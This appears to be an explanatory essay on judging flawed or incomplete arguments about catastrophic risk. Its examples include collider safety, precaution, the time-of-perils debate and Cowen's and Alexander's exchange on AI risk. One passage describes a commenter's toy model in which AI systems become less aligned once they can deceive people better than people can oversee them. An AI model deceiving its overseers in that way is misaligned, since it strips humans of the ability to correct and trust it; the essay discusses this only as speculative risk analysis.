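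Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found that the Moon's survival is weaker evidence of RHIC's safety than the physicists first claimed. On their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were practically certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, and the chance of the Moon surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or effectively zero. But if RHIC had only a one-in-10,000 chance of making one, we should expect about one on the Moon so far, and the chance of there having been none is e⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster at RHIC but is no clear evidence against a one-in-10,000 risk. The four physicists described bounds of about this size as leaving "a comfortable margin of error" in the first version of their paper.

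With six billion people alive at the time, a one-in-10,000 risk of killing everyone means an average of 600,000 deaths. After Kent's criticism, the four improved their weakest bound to one in 100,000 and stopped calling it comfortable. The physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz had a much tighter bound of one in 50 million over RHIC's planned ten years. That still allows for an average of 120 deaths, and Kent doubts that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He also stresses that these figures are upper limits, not estimates. The true risk could have been zero, and was zero if the accepted theories were right.

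Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had already played devil's advocate by looking for assumptions that could fail. RHIC collides gold with gold, whereas the useful figures for the Moon come from collisions involving iron. If only gold-gold collisions make dangerous strangelets, the Moon gives no bound. The bound could also fail because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up before it could do harm, while a collider's head-on collisions could make slow ones.

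Dar and his colleagues avoided the problem of speed by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Slow strangelets made there would drift into newly forming stars and blow them up, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. But Kent pointed out that a strangelet might decay after, say, an hour, which is long enough to start a runaway reaction on Earth but too short to reach a star. He didn't think any of this was likely, but he objected that nobody can trust a bound of one in 50 million unless they are at least that sure of every assumption behind it.

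Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar's argument. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than 100,000 times the stated risk. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another weakness in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that planets usually survive. After correcting for this flaw, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

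The argument about black holes changed more often, as Johnson (2017) recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, on certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) could. CERN, the laboratory building the LHC, replied in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that physicists widely accept but had not observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it. CERN then stopped relying on evaporation and commissioned new work.

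Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, gave several reasons to expect black holes made in colliders to evaporate, then asked what would happen if those reasons were all wrong. If colliders could make black holes, cosmic rays would be making them too. Charged ones would slow down in matter and stop inside the Earth or, if heavier, the Sun, both of which have lasted for billions of years. The old cosmic-ray argument did not cover neutral ones, which would fly straight through the Earth and the Sun and so could not be ruled out as a danger by the survival of either.

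To fill it, Giddings and Mangano considered how gravity would have to behave for the LHC to make black holes. Space would need extra dimensions that make gravity unusually strong at short distances. If the extra strength fades within about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it extends beyond about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the very dense remains of dead stars, yet astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies at every distance. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed this, and Johnson reports that they answered only some of his points.

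Ord and colleagues praised the LHC safety report but argued that it should not be the last word. Suppose society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument is one in 10,000, which they thought generous, the probability of disaster given such a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument, and they asked for an interdisciplinary group to examine the risk before CERN relied on the report.

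One reason to choose a figure below 0.15% is that, even if the safety argument has a flaw, a disaster still needs extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes that don't evaporate, and some way for them to lose their charge. Giddings and Mangano consider each of these unlikely, but physicists base that judgment on theories that might themselves be wrong. The LHC has since run without causing a disaster, but that was to be expected whether the risk was zero or one in a million.

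### Reassuring and alarming arguments

Rearranging the formula shows which way a possible flaw should move us:

P(X) = P(X | A) + P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)]

The correction is the residual probability minus the stated one, multiplied by the chance of a flaw. It is almost always upward when the stated risk is one in a billion, because almost any residual probability is higher, and almost always downward when the argument concludes that a catastrophe is nearly certain.

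The correction changes a very small stated risk proportionally far more than a large one. If the chance of a flaw and the residual probability are each one in a thousand, as before, a stated risk of one in a billion rises about a thousandfold, while a stated risk of 90% falls only to 89.9%. This is because the correction can never be larger than the chance of a flaw, and 0.001 is a million times one in a billion but only about a thousandth of 0.9.

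A sketch argument for catastrophe is much more likely to be flawed than a careful calculation. Suppose a reader thinks the argument for that 90% risk has a 70% chance of being unsound, and puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% if it is. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 28%. This is about two-thirds lower than the original estimate, but still fourteen times the 2% figure. To get the risk below one in a thousand, the reader would have to be about 99.9% sure that the argument fails, and lower the 2% figure as well. A reader who thinks the argument is probably wrong can therefore reasonably doubt that the catastrophe will happen, but still has reason to take the risk into account.

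Allowing for a flawed argument weakens near-certainty of doom as much as near-certainty of safety. If someone gives humanity a one-in-a-billion chance of surviving, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed raises the chance of survival to about one in a thousand, a million times the original figure. In ordinary cases, this allowance affects reassuring reports more than alarming arguments, because the reports tend to give tiny probabilities, whereas the alarming arguments seldom present disaster as nearly certain.

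### Where would the numbers come from?

The formula needs two numbers that nobody knows how to measure. Ord and colleagues start with how often journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, about 6 papers in 100,000 had been retracted. A statistical model gave an estimated rate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious flaws may be higher, because many never lead to a retraction, but physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

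Johnson also gauges how likely the LHC assessment was to be wrong by borrowing the figure that about one paper in ten in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contains flawed statistical results. This is risky, because those flaws were largely slips in rounding and copying, and the two unknown numbers in the formula have to refer to the same kind of flaw. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of safety reports contain some slip and the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance given a slip, or that one report in 10,000 contains a fatal error and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance given a fatal error. Either way, the product is one in ten million. But multiplying the 10% from the first pair by the one in a thousand from the second gives one in 10,000, which is a thousand times too high.

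The residual probability is even harder to estimate because no database records what happened after safety arguments failed. The collider arguments failed or needed repair several times, and no failure revealed a real danger. That is mildly reassuring, but a handful of cases can't show that the residual probability is below 0.15%.

A reader can use ranges here, as with an unfilled premise. If the chance of a flaw is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the residual is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, their product is between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 10,000. That range is too wide to settle whether to switch on a machine, but most of the width comes from the residual, so people can see which disagreement to work on. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for using such rough figures anyway, because people have to choose when doing nothing is itself one of the options, and because risk managers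 regularly rely on imprecise expert judgments.

### Several arguments for the same conclusion

A second argument can make up for flaws in the first. If two safety arguments are independent and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster without a sound argument is one in a thousand, possible flaws add one in a billion to the risk, compared with one in a million when there is only one argument.

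Real arguments are seldom independent. Suppose two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, but when the first is flawed, the second has a one-in-ten chance of being flawed too, because both rely on the same theory. The chance that both fail is then one in 10,000, so adding the second argument reduces the danger from flaws by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. Disaster may also be more likely when both arguments have failed than when only one has, since physicists who are wrong twice about the same subject may not understand it. Kent warns of this problem at RHIC, where the bounds from astronomy still depended on theoretical assumptions and might be wrong if the theory was.

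More reviewers don't necessarily help either. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test. Johnson quotes the director of the laboratory that built it, who was "dumbfounded" that his engineers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. They had missed it in the design and in four separate reviews. If each review had an independent one-in-ten chance of missing the fault, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 times, so it's more likely that the reviewers shared a blind spot.

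Sometimes a connection between arguments makes a case safer. The process by which a black hole would lose its charge relies on quantum principles like those behind Hawking radiation. If those principles are wrong and black holes don't evaporate, they probably also stay charged, in which case the survival of the Earth and the Sun shows that they are harmless. The failure of Giddings and Mangano's first argument would therefore strengthen their second. Ord and colleagues recommend this arrangement, in which each argument covers the failure of the one before. They also want other people to repeat the calculations independently, which catches arithmetic errors but not a false theory that everyone shares.

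### Arguments one can neither refute nor trust

Often only one argument is available, and a reader can neither find a flaw in it nor estimate how likely it is to have one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two ways of responding in *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking* (2014). Sequence thinkers break the question into steps, make a best guess at each, and accept whatever follows. Cluster thinkers consider the question from several perspectives and give more weight to the recommendations of those they trust more. They also limit the weight of any single perspective, however extreme its result.

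Suppose a town council can spend its money on safer roads, which would save 5 lives, or on extra protection at a laboratory. According to one argument, the protection has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a million deaths, so it would save 100 lives on average. A sequence thinker chooses the laboratory, and if the estimate rises to ten million deaths, he thinks the case is ten times stronger. A cluster thinker also asks what safety engineers recommend, how similar warnings have turned out, and whether the council is competent to run such a project. If most of the answers favour the roads, he chooses the roads, and the higher estimate makes little difference. He doesn't need to estimate the chance that the argument is flawed. Someone who uses the argument-failure formula is still a sequence thinker, because he adds that estimate and one other guess to the same calculation.

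Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for final decisions, but he grants that sequence thinking is better for developing and discussing ideas. A critic can point to the faulty step in a sequence, whereas a cluster thinker's weights are mostly in his head, where prejudice can affect them unnoticed. Cluster thinking is also biased against new dangers, because a threat that has never occurred will look unlikely from most perspectives, whether or not it is real. In 1999, for example, the safety record of earlier colliders was weak evidence about a machine designed to do something new.

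The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He recalls finding Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history convincing, then finding the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He decided that in fields he couldn't judge, finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was true, so he would ignore the arguments and keep his earlier view.

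Suppose a strange claim has a 1% chance of being true, and a skilled advocate would convince a layman of it 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the layman should raise his credence only to about 1.05% once convinced. A specialist who would also be convinced 95% of the time if the claim were true, but only 2% of the time if it were false, should raise hers to about 32%.

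A layman who follows this policy will also ignore the strange arguments that are correct. If everyone did so, nobody would investigate a new danger until it had done some harm, which is too late if the harm is the end of the world. So the policy works only if some people can tell the field's good arguments from its bad ones and others can trust them.

That trust was a problem at CERN because, as Johnson notes, all five members of the LHC's safety group came from CERN's own theory division, and half the world's particle physicists did research there. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the safety reports, later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion" because he thought the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter. Johnson advises judges who can't follow the physics to look at what they can assess, such as the scientists' stake in the result and what they say about the same physics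 outside the dispute. He also suggests giving more weight to short, simple safety arguments, since a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for bias in choosing assumptions and data.

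## Is a merely possible catastrophe reason enough to act?

A sketch argument sometimes establishes only that a catastrophe is possible, in the weak sense that nobody has ruled it out. Some philosophers think this can be enough to justify action if the stakes are high. Others reply that anyone can describe a possible catastrophe, and that those calling for action must first give evidence that the one they fear is at all likely.

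### Foreshortening the conditional

In the 2000s, many ethicists wrote about what nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, might do to human beings. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused some of them of "foreshortening the conditional". They start with an "if" about a technology that may never exist, but by the "then" they treat it as inevitable and its consequences as urgent.

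One of his examples concerns immortality. One can reasonably say that if people could ever cure ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But enthusiasts shorten this to the charge that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a treatment within fifty years, and a 90% chance that withholding it would be gravely wrong if it existed. The probability that both are true is 0.9%, but listeners who hear only the shortened version will judge the charge by the 90%.

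Nordmann contrasts this with the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current warming trends continue. People who heard that claim examined the "if" by asking whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them.

He also shows how writers forget the "if". A *Guardian* article defended a forecast of routine brain implants within 30 years by pointing to the fierce debate about such forecasts, without consulting any brain scientists. Other writers assumed that all technology would improve as steadily as computer chips have. Many also confused what the laws of physics allow with what people can build.

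A separate objection is that ethical concern is limited, so people shouldn't waste it on implausible futures. Nordmann and Rip (2009) give an example of what gets neglected in *Mind the gap revisited*. Ethicists discussed implants that would read people's thoughts but mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter moods and even personalities.

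The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that if ethicists refused to discuss speculative scenarios, they would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and have to abandon some of their most important projects. She considers the worry about speculation a distraction from whether people direct their efforts at what is most valuable. In her view, an unlikely outcome can still deserve preparation if it would be bad enough.

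Roache answers the complaint about scarcity better than the complaint about the missing "if". Dropping the "if" is a mistake in reasoning whatever the stakes, whereas the best use of an ethicist's time depends on what else she could study and whether early work would help. Nordmann notes that some ethicists preferred to wait for actual problems, and that they eventually found one in the toxicity of nanoparticles. Waiting makes sense if trouble shows early enough for people to respond, but a sudden catastrophe might give no such warning.

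### Mere-possibility arguments

Risk analysts usually need a well-defined danger before they can calculate anything. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) that their methods had little to offer on the future of nanotechnology. In such cases people often rely on what he calls mere-possibility arguments, which draw a conclusion from the bare possibility that an action will have some effect.

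In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, Hansson (2011) proposes five steps for assessing mere-possibility arguments. The first is to look for arguments that point in different directions. Scientists then try to refute each argument or make it more specific. Next come two symmetry tests, one of which checks whether an opposite effect is equally possible, which would cancel the argument.

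Suppose a company wants to release a bacterium that digests plastic in the sea. An opponent says that it might mutate and poison fish. A supporter can answer that it might mutate and protect fish from disease. If neither has anything more to say, the two possibilities cancel and neither is a reason to act. But if a biologist finds that the bacterium is one common mutation away from making a known fish toxin, and nobody finds a similar route to the benefit, the opponent has begun to fill in the missing premises and the possibilities no longer cancel.

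The test requires judging two possibilities equally plausible and equally important, which is a rough judgment about probability and value even if nobody writes down a number. It also doesn't show that the action is safe, because two bad arguments may cancel each other out while a third danger goes unnoticed.

In the fourth step, Hansson asks how serious the surviving arguments are. He looks for novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems. The bacterium is a concern on all three counts, because it is new, could spread through every ocean, and would enter an ecosystem that nobody fully understands. By contrast, when physicists argued that cosmic rays had long caused the same collisions as their machine, they were in effect denying that the machine was novel.

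The last step is hypothetical retrospection, in which decision-makers imagine looking back after things have gone well or badly and seek a choice they could defend either way. The company's directors might find it easy to defend a trial in a sealed tank, even if it killed every fish in it, but they would find it much harder to defend an untested release that killed fish at sea.

*Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* applies similar methods to speculation about the brain. According to the paper, mere-possibility arguments may seem hard to refute at first, but science combined with an analysis of their reasoning can defeat them.

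### The precautionary principle

People who want to act before the evidence is complete often appeal to the precautionary principle. Under a well-known version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle has many other versions, which lead to very different recommendations.

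The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that versions of the precautionary principle share a three-part structure. The damage condition is how bad the possible effect must be. The knowledge condition is how much evidence must link the activity to that effect. The remedy is what to do when both conditions hold, such as banning the activity, delaying it or studying it further. Changing any of the three produces a different principle, so we learn little about what a person would do from hearing that they support "the precautionary principle".

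The version that is easiest for an incomplete argument to satisfy sets the damage condition at catastrophe, the knowledge condition at mere possibility and the remedy at a ban. Manson argued that this version defeats itself because it can both require and forbid the same ban. Suppose a government applies it to a new drought-resistant wheat. The wheat might spread a plant disease and cause a global famine, so the government must ban it. But a ban might also cause a famine in the next great drought, so the government must not ban it.

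One repair is to require better evidence of a threat. The philosophers John Weckert and James Moor limit the principle to credible threats, which rules out most far-fetched stories about wheat. Roache objects that this leaves out some dangers that even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would include, because a severe enough outcome can justify preparation even if it is very unlikely. A second repair is to choose a milder remedy. Growing the wheat in isolated fields for two years would probably cause neither famine, so a government can respond to both possibilities without contradicting itself.

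### Is a 1 per cent credence enough?

A reader can also use expected value to decide whether to act on a possibility. For each model of how the world might work, the reader multiplies the credence the model deserves by the value an action would have if the model were right, then adds up the results. Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments led the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell to the general rule in the title of his *Rule high stakes in, not out*.

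His main example is preventing human extinction. If the risk of extinction were 10% in every century forever, humanity could expect to complete only about nine more centuries, and removing this century's risk would add just one. The benefit is enormous only if the risk is high now but will soon fall very low and stay there. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis. David Thorstad, whose very low estimate of AI risk appeared among the reviews of Carlsmith's report, had argued in 2022 that the hypothesis is probably false.

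Yetter-Chappell's reply has four premises:

1. The right measure of an action's importance is its expected value across all models.
2. If the time of perils hypothesis is true, preventing extinction is enormously valuable.
3. The hypothesis deserves a credence that isn't negligible, and even 1% would do.
4. No comparably credible model makes preventing extinction enormously harmful.

So preventing extinction has enormous expected value, even if the reader places 99% of their credence in models on which it achieves little.

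Suppose a safety programme would save 10 lives on a model with a credence of 99%, and a million lives on a model with a credence of 1%. The expected number of lives saved is 9.9 + 10,000, so the likelier model hardly matters. If the second model deserved a credence of one in a billion, it would add only 0.001 lives. If it kept its 1% but a third model, also at 1%, implied that the programme would cause a million deaths, the two large terms would cancel and leave about 10. The result therefore depends on the third and fourth premises.

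In a December 2025 reply, Thorstad called this way of arguing a "nontrivial probability gambit". A critic says that a claim is implausible to begin with and lacks evidence. The defender doesn't dispute either point, but assigns the claim a modest probability and argues that the stakes are high enough to justify acting on it. Thorstad raises three objections to this move.

The first is that anyone can play what he calls the naming game. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. If a modest credence needs no argument, his opponents must give one to this future too, and then look for equally strange good futures to offset it. Religious thinkers know the problem as the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Critics replied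 that there might be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad thinks the only way out is to argue about how likely each possibility is.

Thorstad's second objection is that most of the countless detailed claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because most of them exclude one another. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that yield the largest values also require several things to be true together. Extinction risk must be about 10–20% this century, fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. He doesn't think it obvious that all this deserves a credence near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

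Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that it is far more plausible than the time of carols, because people want to survive and will work to reduce the risk, whereas nobody wants endless carols. There are also many ways for risk to fall. This is good support for the broad claim that the risk will fall a lot. But the enormous value depends on the narrower claim that it will fall very far and stay there for a million years or more. Combining the credence for the broad claim with the stakes of the narrow one overstates the expected value.

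Thorstad's third objection is that each use of the gambit greatly reduces the expected value of acting. Suppose one action seems 10²⁰ times as valuable as another, but only if ten doubtful claims are all true. If each claim deserves a credence of 1% given that the earlier ones are true, their joint probability is 10⁻²⁰ and the advantage disappears. This calculation is prone to the same errors as any long product of probabilities.

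Low probabilities also give a reason to doubt the first premise. Some philosophers would ignore any outcome whose probability is below a threshold, and one threshold that Thorstad cites is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The combined probability of eight necessary claims at 1% each would fall below it. But people who always follow expected value have a different problem, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They would give up 100 more years of life, and almost certainly die at once, for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough life.

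Yetter-Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread him. He had been explaining how expected value works, and the 1% was only an illustration for readers who found it reasonable. He objected that Thorstad's paper went from "probably false" to doubting the importance of preventing extinction, when it needed to show that the hypothesis was *negligibly* probable. He had also included the fourth premise from the start, as a proviso about other possibilities cancelling the high stakes.

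He added that the real dispute is about priors, the credences people have before they hear an argument. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions as extreme as Thorstad finds his. One, as he reads Thorstad, is that people could not possibly settle other star systems within two thousand years. He thinks neither side may treat its own priors as the default and demand that the other supply all the evidence. Thorstad replied that his academic readers already understand expected value, and that he leaves out his own credences because his papers don't establish exact figures.

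Yetter-Chappell is right that a claim that is probably false can still matter. But Thorstad is right that this doesn't justify giving any particular claim a credence of 1%. The argument can help someone who already gives the time of perils hypothesis 1% reach a decision, but it gives someone whose credence is 10⁻²⁰ no reason to change her mind.

It can be hard to tell which view is overconfident. A commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out* pointed out that a credence of 10⁻²⁰ in the time of perils hypothesis sounds absurdly confident. But someone who gives it 10% must think that, if humanity reaches some far-off century, the chance of extinction in that century is close to zero, which sounds just as confident.

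The commenter later withdrew this objection. The risk could fall gradually, to about 1/N in the Nth century, because surviving so many centuries would itself be evidence of low risk. The expected length of the future is then infinite if there is no limit on how long humanity can last, but it grows very slowly as that limit rises. If the risk is 1/10 this century, 1/11 in the next and so on, and humanity can't last more than a billion years, the expected future is only about 125 centuries. That is much longer than nine centuries, but the risk has to fall faster, or the value of each century has to grow, to reach an astronomical figure.

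### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), took uncertainty as a reason to go ahead with AI. He argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press when it was new, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He called extinction from AI a distant possibility, but said the same of every other future people might imagine. He also warned that people who keep arguing about the future tend to talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than how a society holds together.

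Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that Cowen had reasoned from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He looked for a better argument behind this and rejected three candidates, using the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

Perhaps Cowen was relying on a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar cases. Of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none has killed everyone. Alexander answers that about a dozen human-like species have had more intelligent successors, and he says the successors wiped them out every time. That record is shaky, because some of those species may have died out for other reasons. But his point is that choosing one comparison over the other requires an argument, and for alien starships we have no past cases from which to take a base rate.

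Nor does extinction have a 1% chance just because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes. If it did, anyone could lower the estimate by thinking of more things the aliens on the starship might want. The last candidate was to treat a danger nobody has proved as having zero probability. Alexander compares this to early assurances that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

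*Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* offers a more sympathetic reading of Cowen, that uncertainty counts against any *particular* prediction. This argument is sound against a detailed story but much weaker against "AI will kill everyone somehow", which covers many stories. A commenter there added that radical uncertainty should make optimists more worried and pessimists less so.

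Alexander makes a similar mistake in the other direction when he says that a statement we know nothing about deserves a probability of 50%. The claims that AI will kill everyone, that it will make everyone rich, and that it will change very little are mutually exclusive, so they can't all have a probability of 50%. Complete ignorance doesn't justify any particular number, and Alexander's own estimate of 33% for extinction from AI needs support as much as Cowen's "distant possibility" does.

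Cowen also asked for a model that could be tested against data. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him from the EconTalk podcast in 2023. He said that people who worried about COVID or climate change could point to such models, but that after some twenty years of discussion there was no such model of how AI would end the world.

A commenter on *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* built a simple model in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human wishes, then rapidly become less aligned once they are better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The commenter reported that Cowen thought the model was cool but not actual evidence, and the commenter agreed.

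They were right, because the model's author chose the rule that produces the result. Such a model becomes evidence only when people measure how quickly deception and oversight improve, or check its predictions. Carlsmith's estimate has the same limitation, because it multiplies his credences in six premises. Cowen's demand is therefore fair as a request for evidence, but the lack of a tested model is at most weak evidence of safety, as it was for global warming in 1920.

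### Who has to fill the gaps?

In law, the "burden of proof" is the duty to support a claim or lose the case. Arguments about catastrophe have no judge, and people often use the term just to make the other side do the arguing. Who must fill the gaps should depend instead on what somebody wants to do with the conclusion.

If the question is only what to believe, neither side should be presumed right. Someone who says "this will destroy us" needs evidence, and so does someone who says "this is safe." Someone who says "I doubt it, but I don't know" is claiming much less. High stakes make the question more important, but they don't make the catastrophe more likely.

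The evidence needed to justify an action depends on how much would be lost if the action turned out to be a mistake. Suppose a mining company wants to use a new microbe to extract metal from ore. If the microbe is dangerous, it will do $10 billion of damage. A ban would prevent the damage but give up $1 billion of benefits, so it is worth its cost only if the probability of danger is above 10%.

A research project costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of detecting the danger, if it exists, in time for a ban. Detection would save $9 billion, the damage avoided minus the cost of the ban. If p is the probability that the danger exists, the project is worthwhile when p × 0.2 × $9 billion is more than $10 million, which requires p to be above about 0.6%. If the research also has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless microbe, leading to a needless ban, the threshold rises to about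 1.1%.

An incomplete argument that justifies a credence of 2% therefore justifies funding the research but not banning the microbe. This doesn't make all speculative research worthwhile, because the $10 million might do more good elsewhere, as Nordmann would point out. If a danger is merely possible and we have no reason to think it more likely than a thousand others, it doesn't justify even the research.

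People who want a ban have more premises to fill in. They need reasons to think that the danger is likely enough, that the ban would prevent it, and that whatever people do instead wouldn't be as dangerous. The harms of a ban also go beyond lost profits. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, complains that those who worry about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. A temporary ban needs less evidence than a permanent one because it does less harm, provided the government actually lifts it.

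The people who have to persuade the regulator may not be able to get the evidence. Only the mining company has the microbe, so the company's critics can't test whether the microbe survives outside the mine. If the regulator required the critics to prove the danger first, the company could win by refusing to run the test. The regulator can instead make the company test the microbe and publish the results, while still requiring the critics to make the case for a ban.

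With the figures above, the research could determine what to do next. An alarm would raise the credence in danger from 2% to about 29%, enough to justify the ban. If the research found nothing, the credence would fall only to about 1.6%, because the research had just a 20% chance of detecting a real danger.

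## How can an incomplete argument be tested premise by premise?

Research into a possible danger is worth doing only if it tests a premise that the conclusion depends on. That premise can be hard to find in a sketch argument, because readers tend to attack the claim they find silliest, while the argument may depend more on an unstated premise. Risk analysts and philosophers of argument have developed several methods for finding it.

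"Grey goo" is a good argument to test premise by premise because later writers filled in many of its gaps. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building things atom by atom. Freitas (2000) quotes the central passage in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. Drexler imagined tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen, copy themselves quickly and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He thought a simple laboratory accident could start this, and noted that people already have trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies.

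### Argument maps and critical questions

An argument map is a diagram with the conclusion at the top and arrows leading up to it from the reasons. The mapper rewrites each claim in a text as a full sentence and decides which claims support which. Premises that work only in combination share an arrow. In Drexler's passage, "the replicators would spread quickly" and "nobody could stop them" share an arrow because neither leads to disaster by itself. Any claim without an arrow into it has no support. But the map includes only claims that somebody has stated, so it won't show missing premises.

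The philosopher Douglas Walton's critical questions help to find missing premises. Walton catalogued common patterns of everyday reasoning, such as arguing from an expert's opinion, from an analogy or from a cause to its effect, and wrote a short list of questions for each. The user identifies the pattern behind each step in the argument, asks its questions and lists the ones the argument leaves unanswered.

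Drexler's remark about viruses and fruit flies is an argument from analogy. Walton tests such arguments by asking whether the familiar case is as described, whether the two cases differ in a way that matters, and whether another similar case turned out differently. Viruses are hard to control, but people eradicated the smallpox virus. The analogy therefore gives some reason to expect trouble with replicators, and much less reason to think nobody could stop them. Walton's questions don't establish how much an unanswered one should lower someone's credence.

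### Scoring the support for a premise

In 1990 Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed NUSAP, a notation for numbers that people use in policy. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are familiar from any measurement, as in "20 tonnes, give or take 5", and the assessment is a judgment of how reliable the figure is. The pedigree records how people arrived at the number. Assessors who know the number's history score it from 0 to 4 in each of four columns:

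| Score | Theory | Data | Acceptance by peers | Agreement among colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Established theory | Experiments | Total | All but cranks |
| 3 | Model based on theory | Historical or field data | High | All but rebels |
| 2 | Computational model | Calculated data | Medium | Competing schools |
| 1 | Statistical processing | Educated guesses | Low | Embryonic field |
| 0 | Definitions | Uneducated guesses | None | No opinion |

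The physical law that relates an object's temperature to the heat it radiates would score 4 in every column. Freitas also uses Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat. That estimate might score 2 for theory, 2 for data and 1 in each of the last two columns, since nobody has built a replicator and few people have studied the question. It's better to keep the four scores separate, because averaging them can hide a complete lack of data when the theory score is good.

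In 2009, Roger Flage and Terje Aven published a simpler test that rates the knowledge behind a probability. The analyst asks whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether there is plenty of reliable and relevant data, whether experts agree, and whether people understand the phenomenon well enough to predict it accurately. The knowledge is strong if every answer is yes, weak if any answer is clearly no (for example, because the data don't exist or the experts strongly disagree), and moderate otherwise.

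A probability can't by itself show how much knowledge supports it. Someone may assign a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a new machine working, but the first figure is based on strong knowledge and the second may be a guess. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) consider whether risk analysis needs more than probabilities, given that the analyst and the decision-maker are usually different people. The decision-maker may see only the figures, without knowing which ones the analyst guessed.

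### What if an assumption fails?

Aven's 2013 method of assumption-deviation risk starts with a list of the assumptions behind a risk estimate. For each one, the analyst asks how far it might be from the truth, how likely such a deviation is, and what its consequences would be. She also rates how strong the knowledge behind these answers is, then ranks the assumptions by how much they threaten the estimate.

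Suppose a safety report on a gas plant assumes that 50 people are nearby and that a shut-off valve closes within ten seconds. If a market brings 500 people to the area one day in ten, the average number at risk is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 500 = 95, nearly twice the assumed figure. The valve may well take twelve seconds, but if the extra gas would disperse harmlessly, the delay doesn't change the risk. The assumption about the crowd therefore deserves more attention, even though the one about the valve is more likely to be false.

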